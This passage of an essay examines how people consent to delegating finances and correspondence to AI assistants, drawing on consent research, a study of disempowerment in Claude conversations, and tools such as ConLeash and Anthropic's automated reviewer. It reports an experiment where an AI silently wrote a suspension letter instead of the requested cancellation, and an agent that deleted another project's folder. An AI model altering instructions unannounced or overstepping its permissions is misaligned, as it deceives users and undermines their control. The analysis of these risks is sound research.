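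Donors don't always understand how much they have allowed. *Secondary research use of personal medical data* tested 5,258 Dutch patients on a broad consent procedure. Most knew that they would not benefit personally (91.6%) and that they could withdraw (76.8%). Only 54.1% understood the range of research that the consent covered, which is the most distinctive feature of broad consent. Among 254 German patients, 46.1% understood it.

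They may also feel better informed than they are. In *Incorporating biobanking into the future of healthcare*, 78% of donors at a Canadian hospital felt the consent discussion had given them enough understanding, but only 20% recalled hearing that for-profit drug companies might use their samples. Some of the others had probably heard this and forgotten it.

Ruth could give something like broad consent by letting the assistant handle any household bill, including kinds that don't exist yet. But an ethics committee usually reviews a new study before researchers can use a donor's blood, and no such committee would review a new use of her savings. Without an independent reviewer, open-ended permission for the assistant is closer to blanket consent.

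### Dynamic consent

Dynamic consent is meant to solve this problem by going back to the donor. In the cycle that *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes, the researcher first explains a project and the donor agrees to it. The researcher later reports findings or proposes a new use, and the donor can accept, change their preferences or withdraw. The researcher adjusts to the answer, and the cycle continues.

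This would suit an assistant whose abilities change, but in practice few people take part in the later rounds. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot among Australians in a study of genetic heart disease. Of the 226 people who heard about the consent website when they joined the study, 15.5% registered. Across the whole pilot, 91 people registered, and none came back to change a choice. When another project used their data, the researchers emailed the 50 who had asked to be told, and none of them logged back in.

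Some platforms do better at the first step, getting people to log on. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* reports that 75% of participants did so, but that figure includes only people who had already agreed to receive the platform.

The largest test covers 18,212 people who had genetic screening before or during family planning. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, report that 76.5% gave broad consent and skipped ten optional questions about who could use their data and for what. Where the questions appeared seems to have mattered a great deal, so this figure may not reflect a preference for broad consent. On the main website, people had to open a separate page to find the questions, and about 23% answered. Another group of 86 enrolled through a different system, usually because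 of a technical fault, and met the questions as they went along. In that group, 87% answered.

A general permission can also hide objections to particular uses. Among those who answered, 78.2% would let universities use their data but only 33.7% would let commercial organisations do so. If the people who skipped the questions felt the same way, many of them would have refused some uses had anyone asked.

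Another 132 people went through the questions with a member of staff. They said yes about as often as everyone else, but were unsure 2.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for people who used the website alone. This is mildly encouraging for AI checks, since it suggests that a questioner can help people make up their minds without pushing them towards yes.

Only 282 people changed any of their answers, and they made most of the changes within an hour of first answering. In the CHRIS study, which has used dynamic consent for over a decade, 22 of about 13,000 participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018. People may have been happy with their choices. But some people do reconsider when something happens that matters to them. In the Australian study, 42 people changed their answers in the week after they received their genetic results, and 43 did so after learning that the website would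 close.

If Ruth's assistant gained the power to borrow money, an email announcing it would probably not change what she does. Asking her about it while she was already dealing with her finances might work better. If the new power is on by default, her silence counts as permission for something she may never have considered.

### Time, reversibility and who gains

Unlike consent to an operation, Ruth's choice would govern her affairs for years, and her circumstances could change in that time. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that vulnerability belongs to situations rather than to fixed groups of people. Someone who isn't vulnerable in January may be by March, after a diagnosis or a divorce, so they think any assessment should expire when the situation changes. They also list the delegation of consequential choices as a warning sign. Their argument is philosophical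 and mainly concerns emotionally expressive chatbots, but it is a good reason not to treat one successful check as permanent. For the same reason, failing the check on a bad evening should not count against Ruth the following week.

Most decisions handed to an assistant can be reversed, which makes the check easier. If the assistant chooses a poor electricity tariff, Ruth can switch back after losing a few dollars. But she can't recover savings lost in a collapsed fund, or unsend a letter that ends a friendship. Surgery is a good comparison for those few decisions.

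The fourth difference is who benefits when she agrees. Surgeons are also paid for the work they ask permission to do, but they have professional duties and can lose their licence. The company behind the assistant earns more if people rely on the assistant more, and it writes the questions she is asked. It would also suffer if the assistant ruined its customers, so it doesn't always benefit from a yes. But a check that annoys people hurts the company straight away, while a bad delegation may take years to cause trouble.

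### What people want to hand over

How much people want an AI to do varies a great deal between tasks. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults how much they would want an AI to do of everyday tasks that it could do completely. Each person judged nine tasks. They chose "the entire amount" in 15.0% of answers and "none" in 16.0%, with the rest in between.

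Ruth wants to hand over her money and her correspondence. People wanted full automation in 17.0% of answers about personal finance and 25.3% of answers about communication, so her wish is unusual but not strange. For mental health and emotional support, they wanted full automation in 10.0% of answers and answered "none" in 31.8%.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want bounded autonomy, in which the AI does much of the work but a human keeps the final say. One participant, for example, wanted an AI to arrange appointments but ask before confirming any. The evidence that people want the final say is weaker than this conclusion suggests. When participants described how they wanted the AI to do a task, they asked it to carry out the task or produce the result in 48.0% of usable answers, and explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 8.8%. Others may have assumed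 they had that right, since the researchers didn't ask about it directly. The tasks were also imaginary, and most participants already knew AI well.

A person who wants to delegate may not welcome questions about it. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) ran an experiment in which 360 Americans managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They worked with an AI on a letter supporting the startup, then decided to withdraw and told the AI to write a cancellation letter. When the AI wrote the letter without asking anything, 88.3% sent it. When the AI first asked whether they wanted to hear its view or go straight ahead, only 60.7% sent it.

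Some of that drop may be a benefit. Most of the people the AI asked chose to hear its view, which may have given some of them good reason to reconsider. The extra step may only have put others off. Either way, a brief and polite question had a large effect, and Yang recommends asking such questions only when the stakes are high.

### 1.5 million conversations

Surveys about imaginary tasks can't show how people defer to AI in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such deference in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

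The study calls people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Ruth might be disempowered in all three ways if her assistant convinced her that a risky fund is safe, told her whether her son deserves a loan, and wrote him a letter that she sent but wouldn't have written herself.

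A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. For actions, they looked for users who were largely handing over decisions that depend on personal values. The researchers note that adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. They consider such arrangements riskier when informed consent or adequate safeguards are missing.

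One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. It also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message the AI had drafted. Another program grouped similar conversations and summarized them, so researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

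Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The model found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, 0.018% is 18,000 conversations a day.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In the most common pattern for actions, users asked what to say or do, and the AI wrote complete scripts, which they appeared to use unchanged.

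These figures are rough. In a validation test, the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that measure counts a conversation as a match even if the model calls it severe and the human calls it moderate. Because the true number of severe cases is so small, errors of that size could change the estimate a lot.

The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't tell whether someone followed the AI's advice, regretted it a month later or had sensibly decided to defer. They found no actual cases of distorted value judgements in this sample, but people who have absorbed someone else's values may never notice, and so wouldn't mention it to the chatbot. The researchers didn't interview users to find out what they understood or wanted, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have passed a voluntariness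 check.

### Satisfied users

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of the AI. People rate an exchange lower when they realise it went wrong, and someone who has come to believe something false usually hasn't realised it. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, probably because the model often identified those cases by the user's regret.

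Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a choice was informed. If Ruth thinks the assistant will check with her before doing anything big, she may rate it highly because of a safeguard that doesn't exist. Even if she fully understands how it works, her rating mostly reflects how the exchange felt at the time.

The ratings don't prove that the exchanges were harmful, either. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and Sharma and colleagues accept that people may have a robust wish to defer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. But a company that trains its models on such ratings could end up rewarding deference. The researchers tested this on 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, with a model that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't much change how common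 disempowering answers were.

A person's approval of a specific action can be misleading too. In one version of Yang's experiment, the AI was asked for a letter cancelling an investment but wrote one that only suspended it. The AI didn't mention the change, though the whole letter was on the screen. Of the 60 people in this group, 45 sent the letter. Eleven of those 45 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel the investment.

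The other 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, but it is unclear whether they had noticed the change or had adopted the letter's position after sending it. Some would probably have changed their minds anyway, since 43% of those who got the letter they had asked for also ended up preferring suspension. People who got the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the AI had questioned their decision. This was one scenario with scripted replies and no real money, so people may have read less carefully than usual. Even so, a log of this conversation would look like successful delegation, because it would contain an instruction, a letter and the user's approval.

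### Learning by trying

Perhaps surgery is the wrong comparison. Most delegation to an AI is useful, small and easy to reverse, and nobody needs a consent process before letting software sort their email. A patient can't undo the removal of a gallbladder, but Ruth could try letting the assistant pay her household bills for two months. She would probably learn more from a list of 40 real payments than from any explanation, and she could stop if she disliked the results. On this view, her ability to stop matters more than what she understands beforehand.

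This is how people learn to work with a new accountant or a new employee. It also avoids much of the trouble with consent procedures, because Ruth doesn't have to imagine an unfamiliar arrangement or remember an explanation. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do somewhat more of that task, even after allowing for how much they trusted the AI. Good experiences may have persuaded them, but people who like delegating are also more likely to have tried AI.

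Losing a skill doesn't always leave someone worse off. Sharma and colleagues don't count it as disempowerment when people who have GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. That is a useful correction to Krook's worry about lost skills, though Ruth would need some financial skill to judge whether the assistant was serving her well.

But people mostly learn from a trial about things that happen often. Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake in one payment out of every 500. In a trial of 40 payments, Ruth has a 92% chance of seeing no serious mistake. She would then become more confident without learning much about the risk she most needs to know about. She would also learn little from two months of electricity bills about how the assistant would manage her savings, and an update could make it behave differently from the version she tried.

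She also has to notice when something is wrong, because a right to stop protects her only if something leads her to use it. Some failures are obvious, such as an unpaid bill that gets her power cut off. But if the assistant puts her savings in a fund with slightly high fees, she could lose thousands of dollars over ten years without noticing. The better it does on everyday tasks, the less likely she is to check. Most of Anthropic's testers failed to stop a dangerous command even when asked to approve it, and few participants in dynamic consent studies went back to change their choices.

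Trying the assistant can therefore replace much of the understanding Ruth would otherwise need first, if the tasks are small and the results are visible. Before the trial, she would still need to know what the assistant can do without asking her, how to stop it, and what she couldn't get back. A trial with a small part of her savings would teach her something about how it invests, but she shouldn't have to lose the rest to find out what else it can do.

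## What can protect people when consent cannot?

An AI could ask better questions and also rely less on the answers. If Ruth's bank capped what the assistant could spend, the cap would protect most of her savings even if she had understood nothing. Measures like this limit the damage from consent given carelessly or under pressure, but they can also get in the way of someone who knows what she is doing.

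### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, argue that regulators rely far too much on informing people. They criticise laws that require a company or professional to give people a standard set of facts and then let those people decide. They found several hundred such laws in three American states.

They think the method fails because too many things have to go right. Lawmakers have to choose the right facts, companies have to explain them clearly even when that hurts sales, and customers have to read, understand and use them. If there were six such steps and each independently succeeded 80% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 26% of the time. Disclosures also accumulate until people can't cope with them all, even if they could cope with any one.

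Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that disclosure can do harm. A court may strike out an oppressive term if the company hid it, but a signed form makes it hard to argue that the term was hidden. Lawmakers who require disclosure may feel they have solved the problem. And the benefits of disclosure go mainly to educated people. The cable company Comcast, for example, let customers keep their right to sue if they notified it within 30 days. Few unsophisticated customers would have known to do this, but everyone's bills covered the cost. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

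Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts much of the diagnosis but would test each disclosure separately instead of presuming they all fail. When Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades, illness from contaminated food fell by 20%. Similar schemes in San Diego and New York brought no health benefit, but nearly every San Diego restaurant got an A, and New York's scores varied erratically between inspections. After American law required nutrition labels, sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell.

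Bubb is right that these results count against giving up on disclosure. But the successes he cites mostly involve one simple fact about something people buy often. Ruth is handing over a complicated power for the first time, and no letter grade could sum it up.

Some disclosures also work by pushing people instead of informing them. In a survey that Bubb analysed, only 41.5% of smokers underestimated how many smokers die of smoking-related illness. A frightening picture on the packet would tend to raise everyone's estimate, making the other 58.5% less accurate. An AI that began every check with a story about someone who lost everything would have the same problem. With teach-back, it could find out what Ruth believes and correct only her mistakes. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise standard, pre-packaged information, so their critique doesn't directly apply to such a conversation, though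 their point about the accumulation of disclosures does.

### Limits and defaults

The simplest alternative is to forbid some arrangements. Bubb suggests banning expensive, actively managed funds from retirement plans, since hardly anyone wants to pay higher fees for no better performance. He expects a ban to work better than disclosure, partly because its effects are easier to predict. But a ban hurts people who would have benefited from the forbidden option. Ben-Shahar and Schneider give the example of risky mortgages, which let some people buy homes they couldn't otherwise have bought.

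A legal ban also depends on people knowing about it. Some employees in California obeyed non-compete clauses that the state had banned. A limit in software doesn't have this weakness. If Ruth's bank rejects any transfer over $2,000 that the assistant makes, the limit works even if she has never heard of it.

A default is a gentler protection. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe employers who put pension contributions into a savings account unless the employee opts out. Ruth's assistant could similarly start with authority over household bills and get more only if she asks, which would restrict her very little. But defaults work because people leave them alone, as the German shoppers did when a site turned off optional cookies. This gives whoever sets them a lot of power. A company could just as easily give the assistant access to everything by default, and if Ruth didn't change that, it would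 not show that she approved.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period gives people a short time to cancel a contract after signing it. American lawmakers adopted the idea in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly to protect people from door-to-door salesmen, and usually gave buyers three days. They expected the effect of the sales pitch to wear off once the salesman had left.

Few people use their right to cancel during a cooling-off period. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, surveyed businesses that had to offer this right. Of the sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right. Sellers who did both were more than twice as likely to report that over 1% of customers cancelled. Telling buyers probably helps, but sellers who do so may differ in other ways, such as being more honest.

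An older figure in Sovern's article makes it less likely that low use simply reflects satisfied buyers. In 1971 a Michigan consumer agency reported 68 complaints about door-to-door sales, and the customer had tried to cancel within three business days in only seven of them. The agency would have heard less from people who cancelled successfully, so this understates how often the right to cancel worked. But even among customers unhappy enough to complain, most hadn't tried to cancel in time.

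A rarely used right might still deter bad behaviour, but probably not at these rates. If high-pressure selling wins 20 extra customers and one of them cancels, the seller still profits.

More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered the question said the cooling-off right had cost them little or nothing. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* also lists delays and moral hazard as costs, the latter meaning that people may take less care because they can back out.

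Three days to change her mind would do little for Ruth, because the assistant's first mistake would probably come weeks later. If her son is pressing her, he will still be there when the three days end. It would be safer to give the assistant authority over her savings only if she confirms after three days, so that her savings would stay where they were if she did nothing.

### Expiry and cancellation

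Authority can also expire unless the person renews it, as OpenAI's 2025 rules required for assistants doing complex tasks. Hardly anyone in the dynamic consent studies came back to change a choice, so old permissions continued. An expiry date would have ended those permissions unless people renewed them.

It is an open question whether people would renew an AI's authority out of habit. In the app-store experiment, attention partly recovered after a day or more without notices, so a request every three months should get more attention than one before every payment. But if nothing ever seems to go wrong and renewal takes one click, Ruth may soon renew without thinking. The assistant could make this less likely by showing her what it had done with her money and asking her to set the limits again, instead of offering a button marked "continue".

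Expiry can also do harm. If Ruth is in hospital when the authority ends, her bills will go unpaid. It would be better to limit the authority to essential bills than to end it completely.

Being able to cancel easily doesn't limit Ruth's freedom, but it helps only if she notices a problem and the cancellation takes effect everywhere. Many agents reach email, files and other services through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. According to Li and colleagues, the standard has no mechanism for revoking a permission, so revocation depends on the app that runs the agent. Jenkins and colleagues write that when agents pass work to one another, one of them may carry on as if the user still consented. Ruth would be safer if she could cut off the assistant's access at her bank, because that would work even if the assistant didn't stop.

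### Advice from someone with no stake

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that people facing a hard decision mostly want advice, not data. An adviser could look at Ruth's accounts and tell her that it is sensible to give authority over the bills but not over her savings. Ruth would not need to understand every setting.

The adviser has to be competent and on Ruth's side, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider admit is hard to ensure. An adviser who charges her a fixed fee has less reason to favour either answer than one whom the AI company or her son pays. But Ruth has to find the money and the time, and advice may not help against pressure. Belinda Fehlberg found that legal advice seldom changed the decisions of people who guaranteed a partner's debts.

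Customer ratings are a cheaper kind of advice and work well for hotels. They are less reliable for AI assistants, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that seemed to have left them with false beliefs.

### One answer for every website

If people stop reading consent requests because they see too many, another remedy is to let one answer cover many requests. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would require websites to obey a consent signal from the visitor's browser. People could then refuse tracking once, in their browser settings, instead of on every site.

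The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has rejected this part of the proposal. *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the Council moved to delete the article in June 2026 after intense lobbying. Nineteen digital rights groups asked in September for the article to be restored, but the negotiating position the Council agreed on October 21 still omits it.

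That position would instead make websites wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). It would also remove the consent requirement for six purposes, including measuring some kinds of advertising. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and must then negotiate with the Council.

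People would probably think more about a browser setting than about yet another consent banner. But the setting would also be a broad permission, and most people would keep the browser's default.

The waiting period would be a useful rule for AI assistants. Suppose there is a 5% chance on any evening that Ruth is tired enough to agree to something she would normally refuse. If the assistant asks every evening for a month, the chance that she agrees at least once is 79%. If it can ask only once in four months, the chance stays at 5%.

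### Scoped permissions

A scoped permission covers some uses of a tool but not others. Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that offers such permissions. In their example, an agent asks to email a financial report. With an ordinary prompt, "Always Allow" covers every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment. ConLeash instead lets the user always allow the agent to email files from a particular folder to particular people, and asks again if the agent tries anything broader.

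ConLeash checks whether an earlier permission covers an action by comparing where the information comes from, where it is going, how sensitive it is and what the action would change. Users can also write rules that later approvals don't override, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone.

The 16 participants each did three tasks with ordinary prompts and three with ConLeash. They chose "always allow" in 13.3% of decisions with the ordinary prompts and 46.3% with ConLeash. Each ConLeash permission had a boundary, so this rise is less worrying than it looks. ConLeash also allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions based on earlier answers, so people had far fewer prompts to answer.

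Participants felt more in control with ConLeash than with ordinary prompts. They rated their comfort that later actions would stay within what they had intended at a median of 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 3 with ordinary prompts. One participant said it was "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences". Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference.

These are feelings, though, and people can feel in control when they aren't. The reported results don't include how many of the agent's unrequested actions participants refused. One participant trusted ConLeash because it seemed to follow logic "instead of using probabilistic classifiers". But a language model classifies each action before ConLeash applies its fixed rules, so ConLeash can still make mistakes.

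In the 50 real sessions that Li and colleagues replayed, ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. That is a strong result, but they used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to identify those 291. The program also can't handle time limits such as "allow for today", and it failed to enforce three of the participants' 48 rules, including "don't touch my photos", because they were too vague.

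Scoped permissions would suit Ruth's bills. She could pre-approve payments of up to $200 to her electricity company, and the assistant would ask her about a larger bill or a new payee. Scoped permissions are less useful for her savings, because a bad investment can stay within every limit she thought to set.

### Automated review

Anthropic has replaced most of the prompts with an automated reviewer rather than improving them. New Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the reviewer by default since August 14, 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps. The reviewer looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If it blocks one, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

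The automated reviewer stopped far more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study than the human testers did. In real use, too, among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and a model did the grading. In a separate test with artificial attacks, the reviewer still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

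An action can be harmless by general standards and still not be what the user wanted. Li and colleagues ran their 50 sessions through the reviewer before Anthropic made it the default, and it stopped only six of the 291 actions that went beyond earlier permissions. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and the reviewer allowed this as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues accept that Anthropic designed the reviewer to detect danger, not to track what each user has authorized.

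Automated review therefore solves inattentive approval by delegating the approval too. Ruth would have one model making payments and another reviewing them, both probably from the same company. The reviewer might stop a transfer to a fraudster, but it would have no reason to stop a legal but unsuitable investment. Most people will also get the reviewer by default, so they may not know they have delegated anything.

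This is still better than relying on prompts that nobody reads. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and they may review more carefully if they have seen few prompts that day. In Ruth's case, the reviewer could handle routine payments while she approves anything that involves her savings.

### When protection becomes hard paternalism

All these measures are compatible with soft paternalism as long as Ruth can still get what she asked for once it is clear that she understands and wants it, but they become hard paternalism if she can't.

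| Measure | A soft version for Ruth | When it becomes hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | She can raise it after describing what she could lose | She can't raise it, whatever she understands |
| Protective default | The assistant starts with bills, and she can add more | She can't change it, or the process is designed to wear her down |
| Cooling-off period | Authority over savings starts if she confirms after three days | Each confirmation starts another delay |
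| Expiry | She can renew every three months | The company refuses to renew for her own good |
| Cancellation | She can stop the assistant at any time | Someone else cancels against her informed wishes |
| Independent advice | She hears the advice and then decides | The adviser has a veto |
| Scoped permissions | The assistant asks before crossing a boundary | She can't widen the boundary |
| Automated review | She can approve a blocked payment after seeing why it was blocked | She has no way to make the payment |

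The motive for a limit also matters. Suppose a regulator limited what assistants may control because millions of reasonable delegations could together weaken human influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. The limit would protect everyone from the combined effect, so it wouldn't be paternalistic even if Ruth fully understood the risks to herself. But the regulator would need good evidence of that wider harm.

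Ruth might also want to restrict herself by telling the assistant never to touch her savings, even if she asks it to on a bad evening. Following that rule is not paternalism, because she set it herself. If she wants to drop it the next spring, the assistant could respect both decisions by asking a few questions and waiting a short time before it agrees. Holding her to the rule forever would ignore the second decision.

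A firm limit is easiest to defend when it stops Ruth from granting authority she could never take back. Feinberg's argument against slavery contracts applies to some extent to permanent control of someone's money, though such control is far less terrible than slavery. Ruth would also lose very little under this limit, because she could keep renewing an arrangement she was free to end.
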